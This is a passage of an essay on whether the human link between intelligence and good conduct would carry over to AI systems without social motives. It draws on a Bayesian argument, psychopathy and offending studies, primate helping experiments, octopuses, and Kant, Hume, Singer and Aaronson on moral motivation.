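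Men and women resemble each other far more than a human resembles a machine, so the comparison makes it look easier than it is to apply the human studies to machines. Pearl and Bareinboim represent differences between two populations by marking every mechanism that might differ on a diagram of causes. Researchers can often work around a few such differences, but if every mechanism might differ, nothing learned in one population applies to the other. An AI system may lack hunger, a body and a childhood as well as guilt, and each of these could be another hidden constant in the human studies. The equation above assumes that only *S* changes, so it is a lenient test of whether the human results apply to AI.

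### How much evidence is left

Human studies can provide some evidence about a mind without social motives. If *b* + *d* is 0.20, then *b* can be −0.10 only if *d* is 0.30, so someone who thinks such a large interaction unlikely has some reason to expect a higher *b*. How strong that reason is depends on their *prior* for *b* and *d*, which is the range of values they considered possible beforehand, with more weight on the more likely ones.

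Suppose Anna has no idea whether *b* or *d* is positive or negative. Her estimate for each is a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 0.20, and she thinks that learning one number wouldn't change her beliefs about the other. Then an enormous study finds that *b* + *d* is 0.20. She has no reason to attribute more of this to one number than the other, so she should expect *b* to be half of it, or 0.10. The answer would be the same for any other standard deviation, as long as it was the same for both numbers.

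Anna's uncertainty about *b* falls only from 0.20 to 0.14, and the probability that *b* is positive rises from 50% to about 76%. The study therefore gives her only a little evidence that intelligence improves conduct even without social motives. A study of 100 people would have left her uncertainty at about 0.15, so increasing the sample from 100 to a million adds almost no information about *b*.

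People with other priors should draw other conclusions from the same study. The formula, for independent bell-curve priors, is

expected *b* = *m* + *w* × (0.20 − *m* − *k*)

where *m* and *k* are the best guesses for *b* and *d* beforehand, and *w* is the variance of the prior for *b* divided by the sum of the two variances. The variance is the square of the standard deviation, so *w* is one half for Anna.

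| Belief before the study | Expected *b* after the study |
|---|---|
| Both guesses zero, equal uncertainty | 0.10 |
| Both guesses zero, twice as uncertain about *d* | 0.04 |
| Both guesses zero, twice as uncertain about *b* | 0.16 |
| *b* guessed at zero and *d* at 0.20, equal uncertainty | 0.00 |
| *b* guessed at zero and *d* at 0.30, equal uncertainty | −0.05 |

In the last row, a study that found a link between intelligence and good conduct has led someone to expect the opposite in a mind without social motives. They had expected a slope of 0.30 in humans, and the study found a smaller one, so they lowered their estimates of both *b* and *d*.

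Someone who assumes, on the grounds of simplicity, that *d* is almost certainly zero will conclude that *b* is close to 0.20. Lewontin called this assumption a prejudice. The large personality studies, however, found hardly any link between intelligence and caring, which suggests that intelligence mostly serves motives people already have. That is a reason to guess that *d* is above zero, though it doesn't show by how much, and to take less comfort from the human slope.

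Settling whether the human slope is 0.15 or 0.25 would therefore do little to resolve disagreements about *b*, which are mostly about *d*. One good measurement of the slope among people with very weak empathy and guilt would help more than data from another million people with ordinary motives (see "Intelligence in people with weak empathy and guilt").

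## Intelligence in people with weak empathy and guilt

People who feel little guilt and are hardly moved by others' distress come close to supplying the missing measurement. In case A, the more intelligent of them should do less harm than the rest, by the usual margin. In case B, intelligence should improve their conduct less than it improves other people's, and should worsen it in the most callous of them. With the figures used for case B, intelligence worsens conduct when *S* is below one third.

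### How psychologists measure psychopathy

The standard measure of psychopathy in adults is the Psychopathy Checklist–Revised. A trained rater interviews the person, reads their files and scores them from 0 to 2 on each of 20 items, up to a total of 40. Many researchers call someone a psychopath at 30 or above, though some use 25. González Moraga, Garcia and colleagues (2019), in *Facets of Psychopathy, Intelligence, and Aggressive Antisocial Behaviors in Young Violent Offenders*, used the checklist with 269 men aged 18 to 25 in Swedish prisons. Of these men, 4.2% scored 30 or above and 15.2% scored 25 or above.

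Eighteen of the items fall into four groups, or facets. The table shows how each facet correlates with the men's lifetime record of aggressive and antisocial acts and with their intelligence.

| Facet | What it covers | Aggressive and antisocial acts | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpersonal | Superficial charm, grandiosity, lying, manipulation | .06 | .04 |
| Affective | Little remorse, shallow feeling, little empathy, refusing responsibility | .18 | −.16 |
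| Lifestyle | Boredom, living off others, impulsiveness, irresponsibility, no realistic goals | .47 | −.05 |
| Antisocial | Poor self-control, early behaviour problems, juvenile delinquency, breaking release conditions, many kinds of crime | .51 | .02 |

Only the affective facet is mainly about weak empathy and guilt, and its link with aggression was weak. The lifestyle and antisocial facets had strong links with aggression, partly because the checklist and the aggression scale count some of the same conduct. A man gets points on the checklist for juvenile delinquency and more points on the aggression scale for trouble with the police. González Moraga and colleagues mention critics who say that the checklist predicts new crimes mainly through its antisocial facet, which means through past crimes. A man could also get a high total score for impulsiveness and a long criminal record while still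 feeling sorry for what he did.

Researchers often combine the interpersonal and affective facets into "Factor 1" and the other two into "Factor 2". The checklist's version for teenagers has the same structure.

The questionnaire on callous-unemotional traits, which the Romanian adoptees also filled in, has no questions about crime. *Verbal Ability and Delinquency* (Muñoz, Frick and colleagues, 2008) explains that it was built from four themes: concern for others' feelings, feeling bad or guilty, showing emotion, and caring about schoolwork. Caring about schoolwork is an odd guide to empathy. The questionnaire also relies on honest answers from people who may lie easily.

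### Are psychopaths unusually clever?

Psychopaths in fiction are often brilliant, and the idea has a respectable source. The psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley, whose book *The Mask of Sanity* (1941) shaped the modern concept of psychopathy, listed good intelligence among 16 typical characteristics, along with charm and lack of remorse. He based the list on patients he had observed.

In a meta-analysis of 97 studies with about 9,000 men, those with psychopathy or antisocial personality disorder (a related diagnosis) scored 0.15 standard deviations lower on intelligence tests than comparison groups, or about two IQ points. For psychopathy alone, the gap was 0.12 standard deviations. Most of the studies had chosen comparison groups with similar IQs, which would hide part of any real difference, so the true gap may be somewhat larger.

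Charm may be an exception, since verbal skill presumably helps people flatter and lie. Allen, Gullapalli and colleagues (2024), in *Psychopathy Scores Predict Recidivism in High-risk Youth*, tested 254 young men and boys from a high-security juvenile facility in New Mexico. Higher IQ went with slightly higher scores on the interpersonal facet of psychopathy (.13) and lower scores on the antisocial facet (−.22). The Swedish prisoners showed neither pattern.

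Callous people therefore have roughly average intelligence as a group. This is useful for the argument because researchers can compare the more intelligent ones with the rest.

### Studies of clever, callous offenders

*IQ Moderates the Relation between Psychopathy and Juvenile Offending* (Hampton, Drabick and Steinberg, 2014) reports an interaction between IQ and psychopathy in the largest of the samples, 1,354 teenagers who had committed serious offences in Philadelphia or Phoenix. Interviewers rated them on the youth checklist, tested their IQ and asked what offences they had committed. The researchers separated aggressive offences from those that bring in money.

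Teenagers with more psychopathic traits reported more aggression and more offences for money whatever their IQ, but the difference was larger among the brighter ones. Those who were relatively high in both psychopathy and IQ offended most. After 36 months, this was still true of offences for money but not of aggression. After 84 months, it was true of aggression but not of offences for money. By then, IQ interacted only with the lifestyle and antisocial side of psychopathy, and no longer with the side that includes callousness and lack of remorse.

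Muñoz and colleagues gave 100 boys in a detention centre the callous-unemotional questionnaire and a vocabulary test. They split the boys at the midpoint on each measure, making four groups of roughly 25. Among the less callous boys, those with better vocabularies reported less violence. The most violent group had high callousness and better vocabularies. The result only just reached statistical significance, and there was no significant result on the same test for non-violent offences or age at first arrest.

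The boys also played a rigged computer game against an imaginary opponent, who taunted them when they lost. Sensors on their fingers measured changes in sweat, a sign of emotional arousal. The callous boys with better vocabularies reacted least. Muñoz and colleagues had predicted this, and suspected that a lack of emotional response, rather than verbal ability, explains the violence. If so, the two callous groups differed in their emotions as well as their intelligence, despite both scoring high on the questionnaire. Comparing the groups would then partly mean comparing different values of *S*.

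The same paper describes two earlier findings that fit the pattern. Johansson and Kerr reported in 2005 that among psychopathic prisoners, those with the highest IQs had the most severe criminal histories, while among other prisoners, those with high IQs had the fewest problems. In a 1995 study by Lahey and colleagues, clever children with conduct problems were more likely than others to grow out of them, unless a biological parent had a history of antisocial personality disorder. In that case, cleverer children were more likely to continue having conduct problems.

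Tina Wall Myers (2016), in *Examination of the Successful Psychopathy Conceptualization in Youth with Callous-Unemotional Traits*, followed 1,216 boys for two years after their first official charge, for offences such as theft, vandalism or simple battery. Their average IQ was 88. She found that callousness went with more aggression among the brighter boys than among the others. Her coefficients allow a rough calculation of what intelligence did at each level of callousness:

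- Among boys one standard deviation *less* callous than average, 15 extra IQ points went with about 17% less physical aggression.
- Among boys one standard deviation *more* callous than average, 15 extra points went with about 6% more. The published figures are so heavily rounded that the true number could be anywhere from zero to about 13%.

In Myers's data, intelligence had its usual benefit among the less callous boys, and the benefit disappeared or slightly reversed among the more callous ones. Case B predicts this. But Myers tested 33 interactions, using three abilities (IQ and two measures of self-control) and 11 outcomes. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce one or two significant results in 33 tests. She found two, for physical aggression and for total aggression, which includes it. Neither was significant unless she adjusted for the time boys had spent locked up.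 However, her results for arrests and for harming people's friendships leaned in the same direction as those two and narrowly missed the threshold.

### Studies that found the opposite, or nothing

Students show a different pattern. Wall, Sellbom and Goodwin (2013), in *Examination of Intelligence as a Compensatory Factor in Non-Criminal Psychopathy*, gave 372 undergraduates an intelligence test and questionnaires about psychopathic traits and crimes they had committed. (Wall is the same researcher as Myers.) Students high in both psychopathy and intelligence, especially verbal intelligence, reported committing less crime.

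The psychopathy questionnaire in that study gives points for fearlessness, charm and calm under stress, which people can have without lacking guilt. Myers later explained that verbal intelligence was associated with less crime among students high in this fearless side of psychopathy. Among those high in its self-centred, impulsive side, higher non-verbal intelligence was associated with more crime. The study therefore contains evidence for both patterns.

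Several researchers found no interaction between intelligence and psychopathic traits. Salekin and colleagues (2010) found that IQ made no difference to the link between young people's psychopathic traits and their officially recorded offending. Allen, Briskman and colleagues (2013), in *Heartless and cunning?*, studied 361 young people aged 9 to 18 from four groups with different levels of risk, whose parents rated their traits. The relation between intelligence and antisocial behaviour did not change with callousness, narcissism or impulsiveness. This is one of the few studies not limited to offenders or university students, so it deserves some weight.

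González Moraga and colleagues tested each facet of the checklist separately in the Swedish prisons. IQ interacted only with the interpersonal facet, and the model that included this interaction explained just 2.9% of the variation in the men's aggression. Most of the men scored zero on that facet, so a few unusual men may have produced the result. For the affective facet, which matters most here, the estimated interaction with IQ was almost zero.

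Allen, Gullapalli and their co-authors followed the New Mexico group for five years after release, during which police arrested 65% of them for a felony. People with higher IQs had a lower risk of arrest. This link was stronger among those who scored high on the interpersonal facet of psychopathy and weaker among those who scored high on the lifestyle facet. The affective facet showed no interaction with IQ. None of the interactions appeared for violent felonies, or when the researchers analysed the sample's Hispanic majority separately.

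McKenzie and Lee (2015), in *Cognitive Ability and Psychopathic Traits*, studied 221 children aged six to nine, about half of whom had attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder. So that no one person judged both a child's character and conduct, they compared parents' ratings of one with teachers' ratings of the other. Narcissism was more strongly linked to defiance and misbehaviour in children with high IQs. Callous-unemotional traits did not predict misbehaviour after accounting for narcissism and other factors. Muñoz and colleagues, by contrast, had found that callousness interacted with verbal ability in their detained boys, while narcissism did not.

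### Choosing people because they offended

Most of these studies recruited people because they had offended, which can make the results misleading. Suppose a town has 100 brighter callous boys and 100 less bright ones.

| | Brighter callous boys | Less bright callous boys |
|---|---|---|
| Boys who offend | 10 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Offences by each offender | 12 | 8 |
| Average for all 100 boys | 1.2 | 3.2 |

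In this town, intelligence goes with much less offending among callous boys. But a researcher who recruits at the local court meets only the 10 bright boys and 40 less bright boys who end up there. The bright boys have committed 12 offences each and the others 8, so the researcher concludes that intelligence makes callous boys offend more. The bright boys who reach court might offend more because of something else that pushed them there, such as addiction or a violent home. The researcher never sees the bright boys who stay out of court.

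The British survey mentioned earlier found that callous boys who stay out of trouble are not rare. Myers describes a study of 7- to 11-year-olds in which callous children without conduct problems did better on tests of self-control than callous children who had conduct problems. If intelligence also helps keep callous children out of trouble, studies of offenders leave out many of the people it has helped.

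The Swedish prisoners show signs of this. Outside prison, more intelligent people commit fewer crimes. But among these men, once the researchers had accounted for the lifestyle facet, those with higher IQs had slightly more lifetime aggression. Another explanation is that the men with higher IQs told the interviewers more.

This kind of selection also affects boys with ordinary empathy, so it would produce a false interaction only if it distorted the results for callous boys more. Nobody knows whether it does. University samples are selected too, because a clever, callous young man who kept getting arrested is less likely to be at university. The difference between the student and offender studies might therefore come from how the samples were formed, and either result, or neither, could be right.

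Offender studies also cover a narrow range of intelligence. In Myers's sample, a boy one standard deviation above the mean had an IQ of 100, which is average for the population. Muñoz and colleagues compared two halves of their detention-centre sample on impulsiveness. The halves had average vocabulary scores of 77 and 88, so a boy probably counted as high in verbal ability if he scored above the low 80s. These studies provide some evidence about whether an average IQ makes a callous boy more dangerous than a low IQ does, but very little about callous boys who are brilliant.

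### Getting away with it

Arrest records have a different weakness, which is that they understate clever people's offences if clever offenders get caught less often. Etzler, Rettenberger and Rohrmann (2023), in *A Moderated Mediation Analysis to Further Examine the Role of Verbal Intelligence*, tested this with 305 people, including 172 inmates of German prisons. People with more psychopathic traits reported more antisocial acts, and those with higher verbal intelligence were more likely to escape conviction for them. Etzler and colleagues also describe a 1977 study in which Cathy Widom found psychopathic people by advertising in a newspaper. Police had arrested 64% of them, but courts had convicted only 18%.

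This could explain why Hampton and Muñoz, who asked offenders what they had done, found that intelligence made psychopathic people worse, while Salekin, who used official records, found no effect. It could also make intelligence look better than it should in the New Mexico results, which count only arrests. Myers had both self-reports and official records, and expected intelligence to hide the callous boys' offending from the police, but her figures do not support this. If anything, callous boys with higher IQs had more arrests than she expected, though the result was not statistically significant.

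Self-reports are an imperfect alternative because a clever manipulator may conceal more from an interviewer, or boast. Muñoz and colleagues add that evading capture probably does not fully explain the usual link between weak verbal skills and delinquency, because researchers have compared delinquents who were caught with those who were not.

### Interactions too small for the samples

Wall and colleagues mention reviews in which the average interaction between two continuous traits explains only 0.1% to 0.3% of the differences in an outcome. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that explains a share *r* of the differences, a study needs about 7.85/*r* people, which is roughly 2,600 for 0.3% and 7,900 for 0.1%.

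No study described here was that large. With 1,354 teenagers, Hampton and her co-authors had a 21% to 52% chance of detecting a typical interaction. With 100 boys, Muñoz and colleagues had less than a 10% chance. The interaction they found accounted for 4% of the differences in violence that other factors left unexplained, more than ten times the typical size. Small studies reach statistical significance only when their estimates happen to be large, so the true figure is probably much lower.

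The null results are equally uncertain. For the affective facet, the confidence interval in the Swedish study includes interactions of up to about 0.17 of a standard deviation in either direction. If *S* varied among the prisoners with a standard deviation of 0.3, case B would predict an interaction of only 0.09, so the study cannot distinguish case A from case B.

The number of independent studies is also smaller than it looks, because Hampton's teenagers belonged to Pathways to Desistance, a research project whose data other researchers have since used. Baskin-Sommers and colleagues (2015) analysed 1,170 of its male participants and found the most violence among those with both high callousness and good *executive control*, the ability to direct attention and hold back impulses. Joseph and Waschbusch (2025), in *Does Executive Functioning Moderate the Association Between Psychopathic Traits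 and Antisocial Behavior*, analysed 1,330 participants and expected the same result. They measured executive control with the Stroop test, in which people name the colour of the ink while ignoring the word it spells. They counted how often people offended instead of how many kinds of offence they had committed, included girls, and adjusted for many more background factors. Property crime was highest among teenagers with weak executive control and high scores for an impulsive, rule-breaking lifestyle. They found no interaction for violent crime. Executive control is not the same as intelligence, but if such choices can reverse a result in one dataset, a single significant interaction is weak evidence.

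### Which case fits better

The evidence leans slightly against case A. In Hampton's sample, in the detention centre and among Myers's first-time offenders, the benefit of intelligence was weaker or absent in people with more psychopathic or callous traits. No study found that intelligence improved conduct more in people with weak empathy and guilt specifically. The students who benefited more scored high on a questionnaire that also gives points for charm and fearlessness.

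The evidence leans only slightly that way because the tests that isolate weak empathy and guilt mostly found no interaction with intelligence. The affective facet showed none in Sweden or New Mexico, and parents' ratings of callousness showed none among the 361 young people. The interactions that did appear often involved impulsiveness, manipulation or a record of breaking rules. Intelligence may help impulsive rule-breakers offend in more ways, and this may have little to do with compassion.

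Case B also includes a stronger claim, that below some level of social motives intelligence makes conduct *worse*. Hampton's and Muñoz's results support this, but selection could have produced them, and the reversal in Myers's data is so small that it could be zero. A reasonable estimate is that *d* is above zero, so social motives increase the benefit of intelligence, and that the slope among very callous people is close to zero, with its sign unknown. Case C, in which nothing changes until social motives become much weaker than usual, is still possible.

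### The motives that remain

Even a precise measurement among these people would be taken some distance from *S* = 0. The boys in Myers's study averaged 26 out of 72 on the callous-unemotional questionnaire. A boy one standard deviation above that scored 34, and the highest score was 55. Most of the boys she treated as highly callous still reported a fair amount of concern for others. Among the Swedish prisoners, only about 11 men reached the usual cut-off for psychopathy.

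Psychopathy also involves only some of the social motives. The scales measure empathy and guilt but largely leave out attachment and the wish for admiration. A grandiose man may care a lot about what people think of him. According to Myers, Cleckley wrote of psychopathic people who trained as lawyers or doctors to gain status and power. Some of them may have wanted to dominate others, but those who wanted admiration still had a social motive, which a clever person can find respectable ways to satisfy.

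Psychopathic people can also change with treatment. Allen, Gullapalli and their co-authors cite a programme for teenagers with high checklist scores in which those given treatment suited to their traits were nearly three times less likely to commit another violent offence than those given standard treatment. The teenagers evidently responded to what other people did, whether or not they felt concern for anyone else. Psychopathic people may also understand moral rules well, which raises a separate question about whether understanding can motivate (see "Whether moral understanding is enough to motivate").

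Finally, some researchers think that intelligence keeps certain psychopathic people out of trouble by helping them foresee the consequences for themselves. On this account, a man who feels nothing for his victims may still refrain from robbing them because he dislikes prison, wants to keep his salary and expects to live among people who remember what he did. This would count towards *b*, the effect of intelligence without social motives. But it depends on his human body and needs, and on neighbours whose sense of guilt and fairness makes them punish cheats. If this explains why the clever psychopathic students committed less crime, their example gives no reason to expect the same of a mind that cannot be punished in these ways.

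## Intelligence and helping in other species

Nearly all humans share the mechanisms behind empathy and guilt, but these mechanisms differ between species. Marmosets, small South American monkeys, call the young of their group over and offer them food, whereas chimpanzees do not readily share food with anyone. Comparisons between species therefore cover a far wider range of social motives than any human study.

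The two readings of the human findings predict different things about other species. If intelligence builds social motives, more intelligent species should generally be more helpful. If it only serves motives that come from elsewhere, helpfulness should depend on how a species lives, and an intelligent species could be either generous or indifferent. These predictions are hard to test because species also differ in diet, body, lifespan and much else, so a difference in helpfulness between two species has many possible causes.

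### Which primates feed their groups

*The evolutionary origin of human hyper-cooperation* (Burkart, Allon and colleagues, 2014) describes a task given to 24 groups from 15 primate species. A board holding a food bowl sat outside each group's cage. Pulling a handle brought the board within reach, and letting go made it slide away. During training the bowl was close to the handle, so an animal could pull with one hand and take the food with the other. In the real trials the bowl was more than two arms' lengths from the handle, so an animal that pulled and held on could feed its neighbours but not itself. It also had to leave the place nearest the food to reach the handle.

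Each group had five test sessions of 70 trials, alternating with five control sessions in which the bowl was empty. A group's score was the percentage of trials in the last two test sessions in which one animal fed another. By then the animals had had 210 chances to learn that pulling got them nothing. Burkart and colleagues counted only animals that pulled significantly more often when the bowl held food than when it was empty.

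The test covered two species of lemur, nine of monkey and two of gibbon, as well as chimpanzees and humans. The humans were 21 children aged four to seven from Zurich kindergartens, who did the test without their teachers in the room.

Burkart and colleagues then compared eight factors that might explain why some species scored higher. They used AICc, which measures how well a model fits the data, with a penalty for complexity and a correction for small samples. The table shows how much worse each factor did than the best one.

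| Factor | Gap from best, 14 non-human species | Gap from best, humans included |
|---|---|---|
| Infant care by animals other than the mother | 0 | 0 |
| Bonds between mates | 16.0 | 19.2 |
| Social tolerance (how evenly group members get at favourite food) | 18.4 | 20.8 |
| Brain size | 19.9 | 29.3 |
| Bonds between females | 20.5 | 24.3 |
| Hunting in groups | 23.6 | 29.4 |
| Bonds between males | 23.8 | 29.4 |
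| Groups that split and rejoin (a stand-in for self-control) | 23.8 | 29.4 |

Statisticians usually treat a gap of 10 as enough to dismiss the worse model, so shared infant care was clearly the better predictor of helping. Tolerance and bonds between mates also correlated weakly with more helping, but neither had a significant effect once the model included shared care.

Among the non-human species, those with bigger brains helped slightly less, the opposite of what the "building" view predicts. The most generous animals were marmosets and tamarins, whose brains weigh roughly 10 grams. In the last regular session, the lion tamarins fed each other in 98.6% of trials. Chimpanzees, with brains of nearly 400 grams, did so in about 12% of trials in their last two sessions.

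The children fitted the same pattern. Their score was 0.85 standard deviations from the line that Burkart and colleagues had fitted to the other species, well within the normal scatter. *The Role of Ontogeny in the Evolution of Human Cooperation* reports that, averaged over many cultures, people other than the mother provide about half of all childcare after early infancy. Researchers still dispute whether this makes humans cooperative breeders in the sense that marmosets are.

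Helpfulness might have led to greater intelligence in our ancestors. *Cooperative Breeding as a Likely Early Catalyst of Human Evolution* presents shared care of the young as a likely early trigger for several human traits, including larger brains. If so, a link between intelligence and kindness across species would be weak evidence about what happens when intelligence increases on its own.

Burkart and colleagues also tested for interactions between each pair of factors and found no significant ones. This is the closest the animal data come to testing step 3 of the argument, that the effect of intelligence depends on social motives. But with 15 species, the analysis could have detected only a very large interaction.

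### How far the result holds

The marmosets and tamarins in Burkart and colleagues' sample all belong to one family. *Proactive prosociality in a cooperatively breeding corvid, the azure-winged magpie (Cyanopica cyana)* notes that they were the only cooperative breeders in the sample apart from humans. Burkart and colleagues adjusted for relatedness between species, but generous helping may have evolved only twice in their data, once in that family and once in humans. Two such cases could share other features by coincidence.

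Birds of the crow family provide an independent test of the link between cooperative breeding and helping. The azure-winged magpie, which breeds cooperatively, gives food to others without prompting. *Sex-specific effects of cooperative breeding and colonial nesting on prosociality in corvids* compares several species in the family and reports effects that depend on the bird's sex, a less clear pattern than in primates. Other experiments found no helping in meerkats or cotton-top tamarins, which breed cooperatively, and some helping in long-tailed macaques, which do not. Cooperative breeding seems to make helping more likely, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

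A second problem is that 11 of the 15 species had only one group each, according to *Data simulations of Burkart et al. 2014_The evolutionary origin of human hyper-cooperation* (2021). A single group can be unrepresentative of its species. For example, in *Opposite effects of male and female helpers on social tolerance*, Burkart (2015) found that among 49 marmosets, groups with more female helpers were less generous and less tolerant.

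The motive behind shared care is also uncertain. In some species, group members punish animals that do not help with the young, and a helper that feeds infants only to avoid punishment has no social motive. But punishment seems a poor explanation for how much marmosets share. *Marmoset prosociality is intentional* reports that captive group members may hand over up to 80% of the food items they obtain in sharing tests, often without any begging.

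### Whether the cleverest species help most

Brain size is a crude measure of intelligence, so it is worth asking how species rank on tests of thinking. The best-known large comparison, by the anthropologist Evan MacLean and colleagues in 2014, tested 567 animals from 36 species on self-control. *The comparative science of “self-control”* describes their two tasks:

- **Changing location.** An animal found food in the same place several times, then watched someone move it. It failed if it went back to the old place.
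- **The transparent cylinder.** An animal learned to reach round the side of an opaque cylinder to get food, then saw food inside a transparent one. It failed if it reached straight for the food and hit the wall.

Species with larger brains did better. Social group size did not predict success well, so living in large groups doesn't seem to produce this ability.

Among primates, species with larger brains tended to show more self-control in MacLean's study and slightly less helping in Burkart's. The species that did best on MacLean's tasks are therefore unlikely to be the most helpful on Burkart's. This inference comes from comparing two trends, since nobody gave the same animals both tests. Ravens fit the same pattern. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* reports that ravens match chimpanzees and other great apes in this kind of self-control,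 yet experiments on ravens have not found that they help each other.

The self-control results also have problems. Both tasks require an animal only to hold back a useless movement, but psychologists usually reserve "self-control" for giving up a small reward now to get a larger one later. Parrots are good at waiting for the larger reward, but *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation or is the cylinder task poor at measuring it?* reports that they do poorly on the cylinder task. A bird may find the cylinder more awkward than a monkey does because it reaches with its beak.

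Brain size is a doubtful measure of intelligence outside primates too. Chappell (2016), in *Bird brains*, discusses evidence that birds match primates with much larger brains. *Self-control has a social role in primates* reanalysed the results for the first task and found that only monkeys and apes did better than chance. The link with brain size also held only among them, so a trend that seemed to cover mammals and birds may be limited to one branch of the primates.

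Intelligence does seem to matter for targeted helping, in which an animal sees that another has a problem it cannot solve alone and does something about it, such as fetching a tool the other needs. This takes some grasp of what the other animal wants. Researchers have found sustained targeted helping mainly in great apes, dolphins and elephants, which all have large brains. Chimpanzees have handed one another useful objects, sometimes on request, though they seldom feed others unasked. That fits the view that intelligence makes helpers more effective but does not determine how ready they are to help.

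### Chimpanzees and bonobos

Chimpanzees and bonobos are each other's closest living relatives and have broadly similar mental abilities. Bonobos have a reputation for being more peaceful and tolerant, and one theory is that natural selection against aggression made them so, much as breeding tamed domestic animals. If temperament drives helping, bonobos should help more than similarly intelligent chimpanzees.

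van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2021), in *Chimpanzees behave prosocially in a group-specific manner*, tested chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Zambia. They installed a button about five metres from a fountain in each outdoor enclosure. Juice flowed for as long as a chimpanzee pressed the button, so the one pressing could not drink at the same time. The chimpanzees could come and go as they liked during two-hour sessions, about 27 in each of three groups.

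The 29 chimpanzees who regularly used the button pressed it more often over the weeks. They pressed it less when the juice came from a fountain outside the enclosure, out of their reach. But after about a third of all presses (1,174 of 3,636), the chimpanzee who had pressed the button went to the fountain. Because the outside fountain kept juice from the pusher as well as the others, it could not fully separate a wish to help from a hope of getting juice. Van Leeuwen and colleagues accept that their design leaves the motive open.

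Verspeek, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2022), in *Adult bonobos show no prosociality*, tested 13 bonobos at a Belgian zoo with Burkart's food board. Ten learned to work the handle. The bonobos pulled it in 29% of 350 trials but held it long enough to feed another bonobo in only eight, or about 2%. One adolescent female and two juvenile males made all eight deliveries. The adults made none, although they were keen to get food for themselves.

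On the same task, chimpanzees delivered food about six times as often as bonobos, the opposite of what their reputations suggest. But the comparison includes only one group of each species. Two female bonobos took all the food in the trials where bonobos could feed themselves, and others may have stayed away to avoid them. Verspeek and colleagues also suggest that adults dislike seeing a groupmate get food when they get nothing themselves.

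Other experiments make bonobos look generous. Tan, Ariely and Hare (2017), in *Bonobos respond prosocially toward members of other groups*, found that bonobos helped a stranger get food even when the stranger did not ask. Their subjects were juveniles and young adults. Verspeek and colleagues point out that most of the positive results for bonobos come from young animals. Young bonobos might be kinder, or they might just be less able to resist pulling a handle when food is present.

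Variation within each species may matter more than the difference between them. In the Zambian sanctuary, one group gave juice significantly more often than two others, and a fourth never took part. The least tolerant group favoured relatives more than a tolerant group did. Van Leeuwen, Staes and colleagues (2023), in *Group-specific expressions of co-feeding tolerance in bonobos and chimpanzees*, found that the two species overlap in how peacefully they feed together, and that an animal's group predicts this better than its species does. The food-board tests of these two apes compared one group per species, so they can easily rank the species the wrong way round.

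Researchers also disagree about what counts as helping. In *The nature of prosociality in chimpanzees*, Tennie, Jensen and Call (2016) let some chimpanzees release a box of food for a partner, while for others the same action stopped the partner from getting food. Both groups acted just as readily, so their apparent helping may have been a by-product of the apparatus. Giving juice to others still counts as moral behaviour, but it does not show that chimpanzees have a social motive.

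Small changes in a task can make even humans look selfish. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* describes an experiment in which subjects chose whether a neighbour also got a reward. Five-year-olds did not choose generously, seven-year-olds and chimpanzees did so only under certain conditions, and human adults did so in every condition. Capuchin monkeys chose generously only after the researchers delayed the reward, which made it less distracting. Perhaps the young children and the monkeys were willing to share but were too distracted by the food.

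### Octopuses

Humans and octopuses last shared an ancestor over 500 million years ago, and their intelligence evolved separately. According to *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods*, octopuses use tools, find their way around, solve problems and sometimes play, but they live mostly alone, breed once and die young. Apes, monkeys and crows, by contrast, live among others of their kind.

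Many theories predict problem-solving abilities in animals with complex societies and long childhoods. *Pull or Push?*, which reports octopuses solving a puzzle, notes that they have neither. They do eat many kinds of food and live in changeable coastal waters. *Where Is It Like to Be an Octopus?* describes the leading explanation, that their ancestors lost their protective outer shell and needed flexible behaviour to survive.

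Octopuses are good evidence that problem-solving can develop without much social life, and so probably without empathy, guilt, concern for status or lasting attachment. They do not show how intelligence affects conduct in such an animal. That would require comparing how more and less intelligent octopuses treat others, and solitary animals do very little helping that researchers can measure. Some of their relatives do use their flexibility on one another, as when squid and cuttlefish deceive each other in mating contests. But *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* warns against treating such animals as having smaller amounts of a human mind, which calling an octopus "callous" would do.

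Octopuses evolved by natural selection, like every other animal compared here. An octopus that cares nothing for other octopuses still gets hungry, avoids predators and looks for a mate, because octopuses that didn't do these things left no young. Studying more species would let researchers compare more kinds of social life, but all of those animals would have goals of this sort.

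## Whether moral understanding is enough to motivate

People can ask themselves whether they treat others fairly, which an octopus presumably cannot do, and the answer sometimes changes how they live. Rationalist philosophers, most famously Immanuel Kant, think reasoning alone can show an agent what is right and move it to act accordingly. Their opponents follow David Hume, who thought reason only helps agents satisfy desires that come from elsewhere.

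If the rationalists are right, a mind without empathy or guilt could still reason its way to decent conduct, and a more intelligent mind would presumably do so more reliably. In the earlier equation, *b*, the effect of intelligence in a mind without social motives, would be positive. The human link between intelligence and good conduct might then carry over to machines.

### How reasoning might widen concern

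*The Expanding Circle* (Singer, 1981) compares reasoning to an escalator, because someone who steps onto it cannot know where it will take them. The people who first counted by cutting notches in sticks had no interest in square roots or irrational numbers, but counting eventually led to both.

He thinks ethics developed in a similar way. Suppose a woman takes nuts that others in her tribe have gathered, but objects when they take hers. If someone asks why, "because it benefits me" will not persuade them. She needs a reason the whole group could accept, such as that great warriors deserve more nuts. She may say this only because she is a great warrior, but it commits her to taking fewer nuts when her fighting skills decline. Once people are used to giving such reasons, someone can ask why their own group should matter more than another, and they will struggle to find an impartial answer.

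This would also explain why natural selection has not eliminated kindness to strangers who can never return it. Singer suggests that such kindness comes with the ability to reason, which is too useful to lose. His example is British blood donors, who are unpaid and never learn who gets their blood. He also points out that Confucius, Rabbi Hillel and the Indian epic the *Mahabharata* all offer versions of the Golden Rule. His evidence about individuals is weaker. Some studies found that children who did better on tests of moral judgement were more likely to share sweets or help, but a few found no relation.

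Aaronson, a computer scientist then working on safety at OpenAI, applies a similar idea to machines in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (2023). He argues that education has improved people's goals as well as their ability to achieve them, widening their empathy and leading to the abolition of slavery and the emancipation of women. Anyone who believes this, he says, cannot also believe that intelligence and goals are independent in practice. He accepts that a superintelligence could care only about making paperclips, just as a person with an IQ of 180 who has mastered philosophy can care mostly about heroin. But he expects that producing such a mind would normally take some effort.

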